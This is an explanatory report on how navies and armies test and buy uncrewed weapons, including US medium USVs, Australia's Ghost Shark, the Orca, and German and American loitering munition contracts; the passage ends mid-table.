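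On 29 September the Navy ordered ten vessels each from Galliano, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million per vessel. The first should arrive by 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027. Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026) lists Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines as the companies that completed the project without winning an order and will receive the $15 million. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026) also lists Birdon among those that completed the testing, so either six or all seven finalists finished.

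The order is worth about $1.2 billion. The money comes from the $2.1 billion that the reconciliation law of July 2025 set aside for medium USVs, so the purchase does not depend on the 2027 budget. The price per ship, about $40 million, is close to what the Navy might have paid L3, since $31 million in 2020 is roughly $40 million at 2026 prices. The designs differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that competition among commercial builders has made these ships much cheaper. The Navy's earlier solicitation treated payloads as separate projects. If the same applies here, the $40 million excludes the missiles and launcher, and including them would considerably raise the cost per unit of striking power.

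Saronic gives Marauder's top speed as more than 25 knots, its range as up to 5,400 nautical miles and its payload as 150 tonnes. On these figures, the vessel comfortably exceeds the 2025 baseline requirement. It probably can't reach all three at once, because a ship burns far more fuel at full speed and under a heavy load.

Six days before the order, the Navy invited proposals for a second phase of the marketplace, covering "integration and testing" for future missions. *Navy teases next step in key drone boat program* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that a request for prototypes would come in August, so if this was the same request, it came about a month late. The fiscal 2027 budget request covers 63 uncrewed vessels, according to Military Times, though this may include types other than medium USVs.

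### The excluded companies go to court

Two companies that did not reach the sea trials sued in the US Court of Federal Claims in July. The Navy had chosen one of them, Blue Water Autonomy, among others for the Modular Attack Surface Craft, and the company had already invested in building its Liberty vessel when the Navy cancelled that programme. It then failed to get into the marketplace. In its complaint, it accused the Navy of misreading its proposal and applying "overly restrictive evaluation criteria," and it asked the court to halt the marketplace's testing and funding until it could compete again.

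Saildrone, the other company, said it learned of its exclusion from a news article. It pointed to its fleet, which had sailed about 2.5 million nautical miles since 2012. Wind-powered craft much smaller than a medium USV covered most of that distance, so the record is better evidence that Saildrone can run crewless vessels for a long time than that it can build a 25-knot ship. The company also argued that letting it into the trials would cost the government essentially nothing, though the Navy would have had to pay $15 million if Saildrone had passed.

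The Navy had judged Saildrone's proposal non-compliant on all three of its criteria, but dropped two of those findings after the company sued. Judge Philip Hadji ruled that the Navy had acted arbitrarily and "engaged in disparate treatment" (*Saildrone Wins Court Challenge to USN's New Procurement Evaluation Program*, The Maritime Executive, 4 November). He set aside the decision to eliminate Saildrone and ordered the Navy to re-evaluate the proposal promptly, using the criteria it had applied to everyone else.

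By then the trials were over and the Navy had ordered its 30 vessels. The court left that order in place but barred the Navy from committing more than $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion to production until it finishes the re-evaluation. This holds back $600 million, enough for 15 vessels at the average price. Saildrone has not won a contract, and the Navy could still reject its proposal after evaluating it fairly. But the ruling gives the company a chance at money that would otherwise have gone to its competitors.

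The case could affect purchases well beyond this one because the Navy used other transaction agreements, and companies have often been unsure whether a court would hear a complaint about one. Saildrone's lawyers say the decision shows that the government cannot put a major procurement beyond judicial review. They have an interest in a broad reading, but the Navy at least had to apply its own criteria evenly, even though few other rules bound it. The Navy had given companies just over three weeks to submit proposals and picked its finalists about six weeks later. A slower evaluation might have caught the errors that the Navy withdrew only after Saildrone sued.

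### Is the technology ready?

Gassler and Trinque made the Navy's case for skipping prototypes in their April statement. They said the Navy had learned what it needed to know from years of testing with the Overlord ships and Sea Hunter, and that private investment had since produced vessels close enough to its needs. Traditional prototyping would take longer than commanders could wait. Tying production orders to results at sea would encourage companies to spend their own money, and a company whose vessel failed would bear most of the loss.

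They also expect commanders to accept more risk with these vessels than with crewed ships. They compare the vessels to the Scouting Force of a century ago, the cruisers and destroyers that searched for the enemy ahead of the main American fleet. On this view, a medium USV does not have to be as reliable as a destroyer, because losing one costs $40 million but kills no one.

In June 2025 the Navy told Congress that it would spend fiscal 2026 on prototypes to mature the technology and reduce the risk of buying later. Only nine months later it said the market had made this unnecessary. Companies had built more in the meantime, but their vessels had not been through a comparative sea trial to show that they worked. At least six of seven finalists then got through the summer trials. This is some evidence that the technology is mature, but the test may also have been fairly easy. Press accounts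 give no scores, so it is hard to tell.

Sailors on a crewed ship keep its engines running by changing filters, fixing leaks and restarting pumps. The Congressional Research Service lists ocean crossings without a crew to do this work as a risk. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, any contract or other agreement to build a medium or large USV must require a demonstration in which the propulsion and electrical systems run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without maintenance or repair. The company may do this on land or at sea. Until the Navy certifies that the demonstration has succeeded, it cannot accept delivery, and its financing payments are capped at 80 percent for most companies and 90 percent for small businesses.

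Saronic's eight days of trials total 192 hours, about a quarter of what the law requires. The law refers to medium USVs as a category, so it appears to apply to all 30 vessels. The 30-day run is probably the hardest test the three builders still face. If an engine fails on day 25, the company has to start again, and the delivery date of September 2027 leaves little time for several attempts. But the ban on human support systems refers to the Modular Attack Surface Craft by name, so the Navy may have escaped it by cancelling that programme, though Congress could easily rewrite the ban.

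**Maintenance.** A ship that runs for 30 days without repairs still needs them afterwards. Jonathan Panter and Johnathan Falcone argued in War on the Rocks in 2021 that taking sailors off a ship moves much of their work to other ships and to bases ashore, where it still costs money. The GAO found in 2022 that the Navy had not worked out the full cost of developing and operating its uncrewed vessels. Gassler and Trinque accept that the vessels need trained people, infrastructure and the Navy's standard cycle of maintenance and certification, but they do not estimate what these would cost. If maintenance proves expensive, using contractor-operated vessels would shift the expense to the companies, which would presumably charge for it.

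Operating in a war is harder than avoiding ferries and trawlers for eight days, because an enemy may jam satellite navigation or send boats to block the vessel's path. The Congressional Research Service lists the maturity of autonomous navigation and the Navy's plans for using the ships among the issues Congress has followed for years. Those plans have changed several times. The budget request of 2025 described surveillance and targeting as the first job of the Modular Attack Surface Craft, but the solicitation a month later put a fast vessel with room for large containerised weapons at the top of its list. When the marketplace opened, Gassler said the vessels had a number of missions but would not specify them.

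The Navy's answer to this uncertainty is containers, which are reasonable for equipment such as radio relays or cargo. Vessels carrying missiles also need plans for where they will wait, who will protect them, and how they will reload. The Congressional Research Service also lists escalation as an issue, because an opponent may be quicker to seize or sink a ship with nobody aboard. Iranian forces briefly seized two small Saildrone vessels in the Red Sea in 2022 before returning them, but a vessel with a missile launcher would be a much more valuable capture.

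The Navy has started to put its older prototypes to regular use. On 14 April it moved Seahawk into the operational fleet, according to a Leidos post quoted in SOFX's *US Navy names seven contractors for at sea MUSV prototype testing*. In *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, Seck (2026) reported in late October that one of the medium vessels was on its first deployment; the 2023 Pacific voyage presumably counted as an exercise. Deployments like this should reveal more about breakdowns and repairs than the summer trials could, but most of the results will arrive after the Navy has committed $1.2 billion.

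### Small attack boats

The Navy has also been buying much smaller boats, which have already been used in combat. The two main types in 2025 were the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, about five metres long and built by the Maryland company BlackSea Technologies, and Saronic's 7.3-metre Corsair. BlackSea was making dozens of boats a month. Saronic later received a production contract for the Corsair worth more than $400 million, according to MarineLink. Small boats are easier to buy this way because a failed one costs little and a builder can change the next batch within weeks. Ukraine had also shown that such boats could be effective against Russian ships in the Black Sea.

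The trials in 2025 went badly. Reuters reported that August that a software fault had stalled one boat during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix it, a second boat ran into its side, went over the deck and landed back in the water. One boat was Saronic's and the other BlackSea's. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical treatment.

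According to Reuters, the failures came from software faults and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon wanted boats from different builders to work together under common software. After the incidents, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. A boat that works well alone may still fail in a mixed group, and the marketplace trials would not necessarily catch such a fault because they judged each company's vessel as a complete product.

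Less than a year later, in June 2026, a Navy Corsair picked up two Army aviators whose Apache helicopter had crashed off Oman. In July the United States used three Corsairs in strikes on Iranian naval infrastructure at Bandar Abbas. Schuler reports that US Central Command called this the first combat use of American sea drones. The boats had improved, or at least worked well enough for these missions. But the 2025 trials failed at manoeuvring a large group of boats together, which is a different task from attacking fixed targets in a port with three.

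TechRadar's *Pentagon offers $300 million opportunity for drone-launching boats* reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition for another type of boat, an autonomous one that can launch aerial drones at sea. The competition offers $100 million, and $200 million of purchases may follow.

### The Royal Navy's hybrid fleet

Britain has an equally ambitious plan but has bought far less. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "hybrid" Royal Navy, in which crewed warships, uncrewed vessels and aircraft would work together. General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the navy, said in September 2025 that he wanted uncrewed escorts sailing alongside its warships within two years. One part of the plan, Atlantic Bastion, would use uncrewed vessels, underwater sensors, frigates and patrol aircraft to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic.

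The Royal Navy has more pressing reasons than the US Navy to want uncrewed ships. It is short of sailors, and its frigates are few and often under repair. An uncrewed escort carrying missiles or a towed sonar would let it put more equipment to sea without recruiting another crew. The escort would still need maintenance, which is another of the Royal Navy's weak points.

Britain's firm orders by early 2026 were for small craft. In 2020 it ordered four sets of minehunting equipment from Thales, each built around an uncrewed boat, for £184 million. Minehunting suits such boats because the work is slow and dangerous and usually takes place within reach of a control station. In early 2026 the Royal Navy also ordered 20 K3 Scout boats, each about eight metres long, from the British company Kraken Technology for about £12 million. For Atlantic Bastion, the Ministry of Defence announced £14 million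 of combined government and industry money for testing and development in 2025, less than half the price of one of the US Navy's new vessels.

None of these orders was for an uncrewed escort of the kind Jenkins described. To meet his target of September 2027, Britain would have to convert an existing ship or buy a design that a company had already built.

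## Why do uncrewed submarine programmes move at such different speeds?

In May 2022 Australia hired Anduril to develop the Ghost Shark, an extra-large uncrewed submarine, and received the first prototype 23 months later. The US Navy ordered its extra-large submarine, the Orca, from Boeing in February 2019 and waited 58 months for the first boat. Officials and companies have offered several explanations for Australia's speed, but some apply just as well to the Orca.

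| Stage | Ghost Shark (Australia) | Orca (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Co-development contract, May 2022 | Design contracts in 2017, order to build in February 2019 |
| Development money | About A$140 million, then another A$20.1 million | About $379 million planned, at least $621 million by 2022 |
| Who paid | The government and Anduril; accounts of the shares differ | The Navy, after Boeing had paid for an earlier demonstrator |
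| Prototypes | Three | Five, plus a test boat |
| First delivery | April 2024 | Due December 2020; the test boat came in December 2023 |
| Production decision | A$1.7 billion contract, September 2025 | None at the time of GAO's 2022 review |
| Status in 2026 | Production boats reaching the navy, with no official in-service date | Still among the programmes in GAO's yearly assessment |

The evidence for the two programmes differs in quality. The Orca figures up to 2022 come from GAO, whose auditors can see the Navy's records. Most of the Ghost Shark figures come from Anduril and from ministers who hope to export the boat.

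### How Australia paid for the Ghost Shark

Under the 2022 contract, Anduril, the Royal Australian Navy and the government's defence laboratory, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), were to produce three prototypes over three years, according to Breaking Defense's *Australia signs contract with Anduril for Ghost Shark autonomous underwater vehicle* (2025). The project later became the first mission of the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), an office that tries to turn defence research into equipment quickly.

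Official accounts differ on who provided the A$140 million, and therefore on how much money Anduril risked. ASCA says that Defence and Anduril "jointly contributed" it. The Defence Ministers' announcement of the production contract, *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025), says the government had itself invested approximately that much. Cowan's *Anduril Australia set to deliver first Ghost Shark AUV* describes a co-funded contract of US$100 million, roughly A$140 million at the exchange rate of the time, so ASCA's version probably fits the original contract better. The ministers' figure also covers payloads and production facilities, and the government may have reached a similar sum by adding later spending to its own share.

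The first Ghost Shark prototype arrived in April 2024. That summer an Australian military transport aircraft flew one to Hawaii for RIMPAC, a large multinational naval exercise. Officials count three prototypes, although a photo caption in Shephard's *Anduril Australia wins A$1.7 billion Ghost Shark XL-AUV contract* mentions four.

Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, says all three prototypes came on budget and ahead of schedule. Australian Defence Magazine reports that Anduril said they were on budget and only on schedule, not ahead of it. The first prototype arrived with more than a year of the three-year contract left, which supports the claims about schedule. The budget claim is harder to check, because in a co-funded project the company can absorb an overrun while the government's share stays on budget.

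In August 2024, four months after the first prototype arrived and more than a year before the production contract, Defence announced another A$20.1 million alongside Anduril's own money to expand the supply chain and prepare for production. Under a preliminary agreement, called an early works deed, Anduril was to build a factory in Australia so that the first production boat could be ready by late 2025.

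Australia signed that contract in September 2025. It is worth A$1.7 billion (about US$1.1 billion) over five years and covers the boats, maintenance and further development. At the announcement, Defence Minister Richard Marles said Australia would get "dozens" of boats. He said there was an exact number but would not give it (Defence Ministers, *Press Conference, Sydney*, 2025).

"Dozens" should mean at least 24, so the whole contract comes to at most about A$71 million (US$47 million) per boat. The purchase price must be lower, because the contract also covers maintenance and research. GAO's figure of US$621 million for the Orca comes to about US$124 million for each of the five operational prototypes. That total includes development, so a later Orca might cost less, but the difference is still large.

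### Did the boats enter service in 2026?

Marles promised in September 2025 that the first production boat would be "in service next January." At the same press conference, Conroy said it would be in service in the first few months of 2026. When they opened the Sydney factory seven weeks later, the first production boat had already come off the line. The headline of Breaking Defense's *First Ghost Shark Extra Large AUV delivered to Australian navy* (2025) called it delivered, but it was still in testing. Conroy said in his speech at the opening that the navy would receive it in January (*Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening*, 2025).

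The handover seems to have happened roughly on time. *Australia’s Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential* (Ghost Fleet Journal, 2026), from an anonymous newsletter, cites a Defense News report that the navy received the first boat in early 2026 for testing and acceptance. It also notes that a boat in acceptance testing is not necessarily available for operations.

By October, Conroy was saying that the factory was producing Ghost Sharks for the navy "at an increasing rate." His statement, in Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026), gives no count and no date for the start of operations. The increase could be from one boat every three months to one every two. Australia has probably kept its promise to deliver production boats in 2026, but it is less clear whether any are ready for a real mission.

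### What Australia keeps secret

Conroy says the exact number of boats would be sensitive information for adversaries, which is plausible for a weapon that depends on stealth. Keeping the number secret also means outsiders can't calculate the price of a boat or tell whether production is on schedule.

Officials won't give the range either. In Defence Ministers' *Ghost Shark and AUKUS* (2025), David Goodrich, the head of Anduril Australia, would say only that it was "a very, very long way". A reporter at the September press conference asked Marles whether earlier issues with stealth, speed and range had been fixed, and he replied "Yes" without saying what the issues were. When another asked whether the boats could hunt submarines, Marles said they could do surveillance, reconnaissance and strike, and that people should read those words "to the fullest extent."

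Australia kept the Ghost Shark's payloads secret until 19 October 2026, more than four years after the first contract. That day's press release listed supply caches, sea mines and uncrewed aircraft as examples. *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Luck, 2026) notes that the release gave no specific capabilities for the Ghost Shark, and that reporters at the event learned more, including that the aircraft belong to Anduril's Altius family. *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* (Arthur, 2026) describes the aircraft as a swarm of Altius-600 loitering munitions. According to Ghost Fleet Journal, Conroy said that a Ghost Shark can carry 12 of the mines on display and that the Altius can be used for reconnaissance and strike.

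Newdick and Rogoway (2026) reported in *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* that a video released at about the same time shows the boat launching aerial drones from a 12-tube launcher and raising two masts. The video is good evidence that the launcher works, at least in a demonstration, but it doesn't show how often the launcher works or how the boat would receive an order to strike while submerged and out of radio contact.

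Ghost Fleet Journal argues that the number of boats is a poor measure of what the navy can do. Each payload needs its own testing, procedures and trained people, so a navy could own many boats but have only a few teams able to arm them. Australia has announced up to A$5.8 billion over ten years for uncrewed undersea warfare, including the A$1.7 billion for Ghost Sharks. Some of the rest could pay for payload testing, procedures and training, but that money is planned rather than contracted.

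### How the Orca fell behind

The Orca programme began with an urgent operational need for a minelaying submarine, which the Navy expected to meet quickly by adapting an existing vessel. Boeing had built a large uncrewed submarine, Echo Voyager, with its own money and launched it in 2016. In 2017 the Navy paid Boeing and Lockheed Martin for competing designs. It chose Boeing in February 2019, ordering four boats and adding a fifth a few weeks later.

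Boeing was supposed to deliver the first Orca by December 2020 and all five by the end of 2022. In September 2022, GAO reported that the programme was at least three years late and at least $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original cost estimate. The Orca turned out to need substantial changes from Echo Voyager, and the batteries were a particular problem.

GAO's main criticism was that the Navy had not required Boeing to show it was ready to produce the boats before it started building them. Such a demonstration checks, for example, whether suppliers can make the parts to the required quality and whether the factory has the tools and workers to assemble them. This mattered because the Navy had ordered five boats at once for an urgent mission, so it was relying on Boeing to manufacture a small fleet. The check can look unnecessary for a handful of prototypes, especially when the company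 has already built a similar boat.

When GAO reported on the Orca in 2022, the Navy and Boeing expected delivery of all five boats between February and June 2024. The Navy accepted a separate test boat in December 2023, but the schedule for the five slipped again. GAO's 2026 assessment includes the Orca, but this does not mean the Navy has decided to buy more. In 2022, GAO had advised the Navy to settle the production questions before doing so.

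### Which explanations hold up?

**A commercial design already in hand.** The Orca and the Ghost Shark both drew on commercial designs, but Boeing had a bigger head start than Anduril. Its Echo Voyager was a full-size submarine that had already been to sea when the Navy ordered the Orca. Cowan writes that the Ghost Shark is based on Anduril's Dive-XL, which suggests that Australia saved time by adapting a commercial product. However, Anduril entered the business only in early 2022, by buying a company that made a smaller underwater vehicle, and Goodrich says the Ghost Shark went from "an idea" to a full programme in three years. Echo Voyager may even have hurt the Orca programme, because the Navy took it as a reason to expect few problems.

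The argument about shared financial risk is better, though Anduril overstates it. The company says it "invested ahead of contract" to establish the factory (Anduril), and Goodrich thanked its board for agreeing to build it long before the production contract. Both statements are true but incomplete, because the government was already paying towards production through the 2024 agreement and had strongly signalled that an order would follow.

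Boeing had risked its own money too, but its early investment went into a demonstrator, while Anduril's also went into a factory. Conroy boasted that Australia would get its first boat three months after signing the production contract, though it was closer to four. That speed was possible because Anduril and the government had spent the previous year preparing to build the boat. Anduril could also hope to use the same technology for other customers, and it has opened a separate plant in the United States.

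**A looser requirement.** Australia has not published its requirement, so this explanation is difficult to test. Goodrich says working with the navy and DSTG helped the company understand which missions mattered. This suggests they worked out some of the requirement along the way. Vice Admiral Mark Hammond, then head of the navy, listed surveillance, reconnaissance and strike as missions and added "More to come." He also said he didn't expect the first Ghost Shark to serve for 30 years, as a crewed submarine would. If the navy plans to replace early boats fairly soon, it can accept faults in them that it would not tolerate in a submarine meant to last decades.

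However, Tanya Monro, Australia's chief defence scientist, says co-development produces equipment that meets "our specific needs much faster" (DSTG's *Fleet of Ghost Sharks set to patrol our waters* (2025)). If the needs were specific, Australia probably moved faster because the engineers and eventual users could change the requirement together as they learned, not because the requirement was vague. An outsider can't easily tell such changes apart from lowering the requirement to fit what the company had built.

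Conroy credits the government with getting the "decision-making process and procurement process right." The Ghost Shark did have a small group of decision-makers and strong support from ministers. But the same defence department ran the Attack-class submarine programme, which Australia cancelled in 2021 at a total cost of about A$3.4 billion without receiving a boat. The Orca also avoided much of the ordinary American process because the Navy treated it as an urgent prototype. GAO criticised the Navy for doing too little planning, so a large bureaucracy is a poor explanation for the Orca's delay.

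The size of the boats probably matters more than any of this, because a smaller, simpler boat should be faster to build whoever is buying it. Conroy says a Ghost Shark fits in a standard shipping container, so it can be no more than about 12 metres long if he means the common 40-foot type. The Orca is more than twice as long. It also has a diesel generator to recharge its batteries, so it has to come near the surface for air, and the generator has to keep working for weeks with nobody aboard. The Ghost Shark runs only on electricity, so it has no diesel engine that could break down. Anduril says this also lets it travel long distances without surfacing.

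Australia also committed its money in smaller steps. It paid for three prototypes, put a modest sum into production after the first one arrived, and ordered the fleet once it had all three. The US Navy ordered all five Orcas before Boeing had built the first, so a problem with the design or the batteries could delay every boat. Buying in stages is the easiest part of Australia's approach for other countries to copy, and it doesn't require a company as rich as Anduril. But two programmes are too few to show how much of the difference in speed came from the size of the boats and how much from the timing of the payments.

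### China and Britain

China showed two types of large uncrewed submarine, labelled AJX002 and HSU100, at a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. Analysts estimated from photographs that they were roughly 18 to 20 metres long, between the Ghost Shark and the Orca in length. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton has identified larger Chinese boats, around 40 metres long, in satellite images. A much smaller type, the HSU001, appeared in a parade in 2019.

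Very little is known about how China bought any of them. It has not published a requirement, a contract, a price or an order size, and parades don't show whether a weapon works or how many the navy has. The six years between the two parades are not a reliable measure of development time, because China chooses when to reveal a weapon and may have started the larger boats well before 2019. China may be moving faster than Australia, or it may have had failures as expensive as the Orca's that it has kept secret.

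Australia announced its production contract one week after the parade. When a journalist asked about the timing, Marles said it followed from the January delivery and three years of development. The programme began in 2022, so the parade can't have prompted it, but the parade did give the government a good reason to publicise it.

Britain got a test submarine fairly quickly but has not built a fleet. In December 2022 it gave MSubs, a small company in Plymouth, a £15.4 million contract for the 12-metre boat, which the Royal Navy named Excalibur in May 2025. In an exercise that summer, operators in Australia controlled it in British waters. Excalibur is for experiments, so MSubs didn't have to prepare for mass production and the navy didn't have to decide which weapons it would carry.

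The Royal Navy wants an operational boat, called the Type 93, for its Atlantic Bastion plan. In late November 2026 Britain was still developing the requirements for it, according to Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy’s Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* Dave Allen, who leads Anduril's maritime business in Britain, told Shephard that the company could adapt the Dive-XL for other customers instead of exporting the Australian version, the Ghost Shark. He called that version "a very specific capability for Australia," with payloads that the Australian navy had chosen for its own problem. Britain could save some time by starting from Anduril's design, but it would still have to choose and test its own payloads.

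## How are loitering munitions tested and bought in bulk?

In February 2026, German lawmakers approved two contracts that could eventually bring the Bundeswehr tens of thousands of loitering munitions. Many lawmakers had been wary of arming drones for years. Both are long framework contracts with a small first instalment. The United States also uses long contracts, but since early 2026 it has bought small attack drones through contests as well. Soldiers fly the competing models, and the companies that do best get the largest orders.

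### The German trials of 2025

The Bundeswehr had no strike drones in April 2025, when it ordered two models for testing. Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehr’s 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions* identifies them as the HX-2, made by the Munich company Helsing, and the Virtus, made by the Berlin start-up Stark. The HX-2 weighs 12 kilograms, takes off from a catapult and has a range of up to 100 kilometres. The Virtus is larger, takes off vertically and carries a warhead of up to 5 kilograms. Stark advertises a range of more than 130 kilometres for it.

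All 17 HX-2 test flights in October succeeded, according to DroneXL, a drone news site, while the Virtus missed its target in all four attempts that autumn. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on reports in Handelsblatt and the Financial Times, describes two misses at a British Army exercise in Kenya, where one aircraft caught fire on impact after its battery malfunctioned. In one of the German trials, a Virtus veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into a wood.

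Four misses are weak evidence of how often an improved Virtus would hit, because even a weapon that hits half the time would miss all four attempts in about one of every 16 such trials. The battery fires are arguably more worrying, because soldiers have to store and carry these munitions with explosives inside. Helsing's 17 successes are better evidence, but a successful flight isn't necessarily a hit, and a test range can't fully reproduce Russian jamming.

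The HX-2's reported record in Ukraine was much worse. The Jerusalem Post cites one report that Helsing's drones hit their targets in five of 14 attempts, or 36 percent, and another report that Ukraine had stopped buying the HX-2 after problems with take-off, missing software and jamming. Helsing denied the claims. Even 36 percent might be good enough for Germany. Hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026) reports that the Bundeswehr apparently expects a hit rate of at least 25 percent in combat.

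In December 2025, before the contracts went to parliament, Stark announced the first successful firing of a Virtus with a live warhead (STARK, 2025). When it signed its contract, the company said that joint tests with the Bundeswehr had demonstrated the weapon's "performance, accuracy and reliability." That claim is hard to reconcile with the October results, unless later tests went much better.

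Rheinmetall, Germany's largest defence company, missed the first round of orders because it had no working demonstrator ready for the trials.

### What the February contracts commit Germany to

On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved about €269 million each for the two start-ups, Helsing and Stark, despite their opposite results in October. Andreas Schwarz, who handles the defence budget for the Social Democrats on the committee, said in Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) that having three manufacturers available would let the government and parliament steer later money to whichever weapons proved most capable. On this reasoning, the equal first payments keep the competition going until there is better evidence.

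The €269 million was the first instalment of each framework contract. Documents leaked before the vote listed far higher ceilings, which lawmakers then reduced.

| | Helsing HX-2 | Stark Virtus |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling reported before the vote | €1.46 billion | €2.86 billion |
| Committee's cap | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| First instalment | €269 million | €269 million |
| First instalment as a share of the reported ceiling | 18% | 9% |
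| First instalment as a share of the cap | 27% | 27% |

A newspaper could have described the same two contracts as a purchase of €4.3 billion, €2 billion or €538 million. The ceiling mainly saves time, because the Bundeswehr can order more munitions on terms it has already negotiated, without holding another competition. The companies have no guarantee of those orders.

The committee worried that the ministry would feel bound to keep ordering, and warned in its proposal, quoted by DroneXL, of "de facto budget commitments over a long period of time". The left-wing newspaper junge Welt gives obsolescence as the reason for the cap, since new defences or tactics can make a drone outdated within months. A seven-year framework is much longer than the useful life of most drone designs, so a commitment to keep ordering could mean buying outdated drones.

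The ministry now has to return to parliament before it orders anything beyond the €1 billion cap, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Table.Media and DroneXL describe the cap as a limit on each whole contract, which would leave €731 million for later orders, but Defense News says options could add €1 billion to each first instalment.

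Rheinmetall got its own framework contract on 22 April, a week after the budget committee approved it. In *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall*, Fiorenza (2026) reports a first order of €300 million and an option for tens of thousands of munitions. The company values the whole contract in the billions. The FV-014 has a 4-kilogram warhead and can fly for 70 minutes. Rheinmetall plans to start deliveries in the first half of 2027.

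### Why outsiders can't work out the price

The German government has not published how many munitions the first instalments will buy. Stark says only that it will deliver "several thousand". The contract comes to about €135,000 per munition if that means 2,000, or about €30,000 if it means 9,000. Taxpayers can't tell from this whether Germany is getting a good price or whether Helsing's weapon is cheaper than Stark's.

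Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives quantities of 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtuses but doesn't say which document they come from. These quantities imply unit prices of about €63,000 for an HX-2 and €122,000 for a Virtus. At those prices, the ceilings reported before the vote would have bought about 23,400 of each weapon. This close match suggests that the ministry planned to buy equal numbers of both and makes Großwald's quantities more believable, though it could be a coincidence.

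Even with the right quantities, the result would not be a true unit price. The contracts may also cover launchers, control stations, training, spare parts and qualification, and nobody outside the programme knows how much each accounts for. Unlike the Virtus, the HX-2 needs a catapult, so the two totals may not cover the same items.

### Waiting for qualification

Qualification is the Bundeswehr's formal proof that a weapon is safe, works and has the intended effect on its target. According to STARK (2026), the company has two years after qualification to deliver all of its several thousand munitions. The Bundeswehr can cancel if a company fails.

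Parliament also made series orders conditional on qualification. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) cites a hartpunkt report that, as of November, the firm orders covered only the munitions needed for the qualification tests. So most of the €269 million that newspapers reported as an order in February was probably still conditional in November.

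This arrangement gives the government a strong position. If it had bought thousands of Virtuses outright in February, it would have had to choose between accepting unreliable weapons and arguing with Stark over who should pay to fix them. Waiting also limits the number of munitions the Bundeswehr would have to modify if a test revealed a fault.

Both weapons have passed the part of qualification in which they fly into targets with live warheads. According to Großwald, the Virtus passed at the end of August 2026 and the HX-2 in mid-November. The Bundeswehr carried out much of this testing at its range in Meppen, in north-western Germany. The tests had to show that the munitions hit their targets reliably and that the warheads detonated properly. The Bundeswehr called the tests a success in a statement published by CPM Defence Network as *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich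 ab* (2026), but did not give the number of shots or the share that hit.

The statement also says that overall qualification was still under way. Three weeks earlier, Defence Minister Boris Pistorius had said that technical qualification was nearly complete, according to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026). Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) reports that the Bundeswehr expected its first deliveries before the end of 2026, so that troops could start training. From 2027, the weapons will go first to Panzerbrigade 45, the armoured brigade that Germany is stationing in Lithuania. If the Virtus qualifies around the end of 2026, Stark would have until about the end of 2028 to complete the order.

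On 4 December, hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026) reported that members of an intelligence regiment in Varde had become the first Danish unit to complete operator training on the Virtus loitering munition.

Germany's process is still faster than the ordinary one, because the contracts allow development, testing, qualification and preparation for use to overlap. Soldiers who will use the weapons take part in the tests, so the companies can act on their complaints before full production. However, a late failure affects more work when these steps overlap. The committee therefore required regular progress reports, and the contracts specify results that would end the purchase.

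### Switchblade and its American rivals

The US Army's main purchases of loitering munitions closely resemble Germany's framework contracts. In August 2024 the Army gave AeroVironment a five-year "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity" contract for Switchblades, with a ceiling of $990 million. Under this type of contract, the government guarantees only a small minimum and orders the rest as it needs it. The Army commits money through separate delivery orders, including one for $288 million in February 2025.

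In April 2024 the Marine Corps chose three suppliers, AeroVironment, Anduril and Teledyne FLIR, to provide munitions light enough for a rifle squad, with a combined ceiling of about $249 million. Anduril's Bolt-M and Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 have rotors and can hover, while AeroVironment's munition has wings. The Marines could therefore try different designs and shift later orders towards the ones they preferred, which is roughly what Schwarz wants Germany to do.

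Newer companies are getting contracts of this kind too. In 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force gave Perennial Autonomy, founded in 2023 by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, a contract worth up to $500 million. It covers the Bumblebee and Hornet families of attack drones and drones that intercept other drones. In August AEVEX Aerospace won a $41 million contract for one-way attack drones, according to Singsit (2026), in *AEVEX wins $41m contract for one-way attack drones*.

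### The Drone Dominance contests

The Pentagon launched the Drone Dominance Program in December 2025 to buy very large numbers of small, cheap attack drones. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers by watching video from the drone's camera. They are closer to one-way attack drones than to loitering munitions such as the Virtus, though some can fly the last stretch to a target the operator has selected without being steered.

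The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program has $1.1 billion to spend over two years, with four main contests, called Gauntlets, about six months apart, according to a Pentagon release in Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). Companies supply the drones, and military operators fly them on set missions. The Pentagon ranks the results and gives larger orders to companies that rank higher.

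| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
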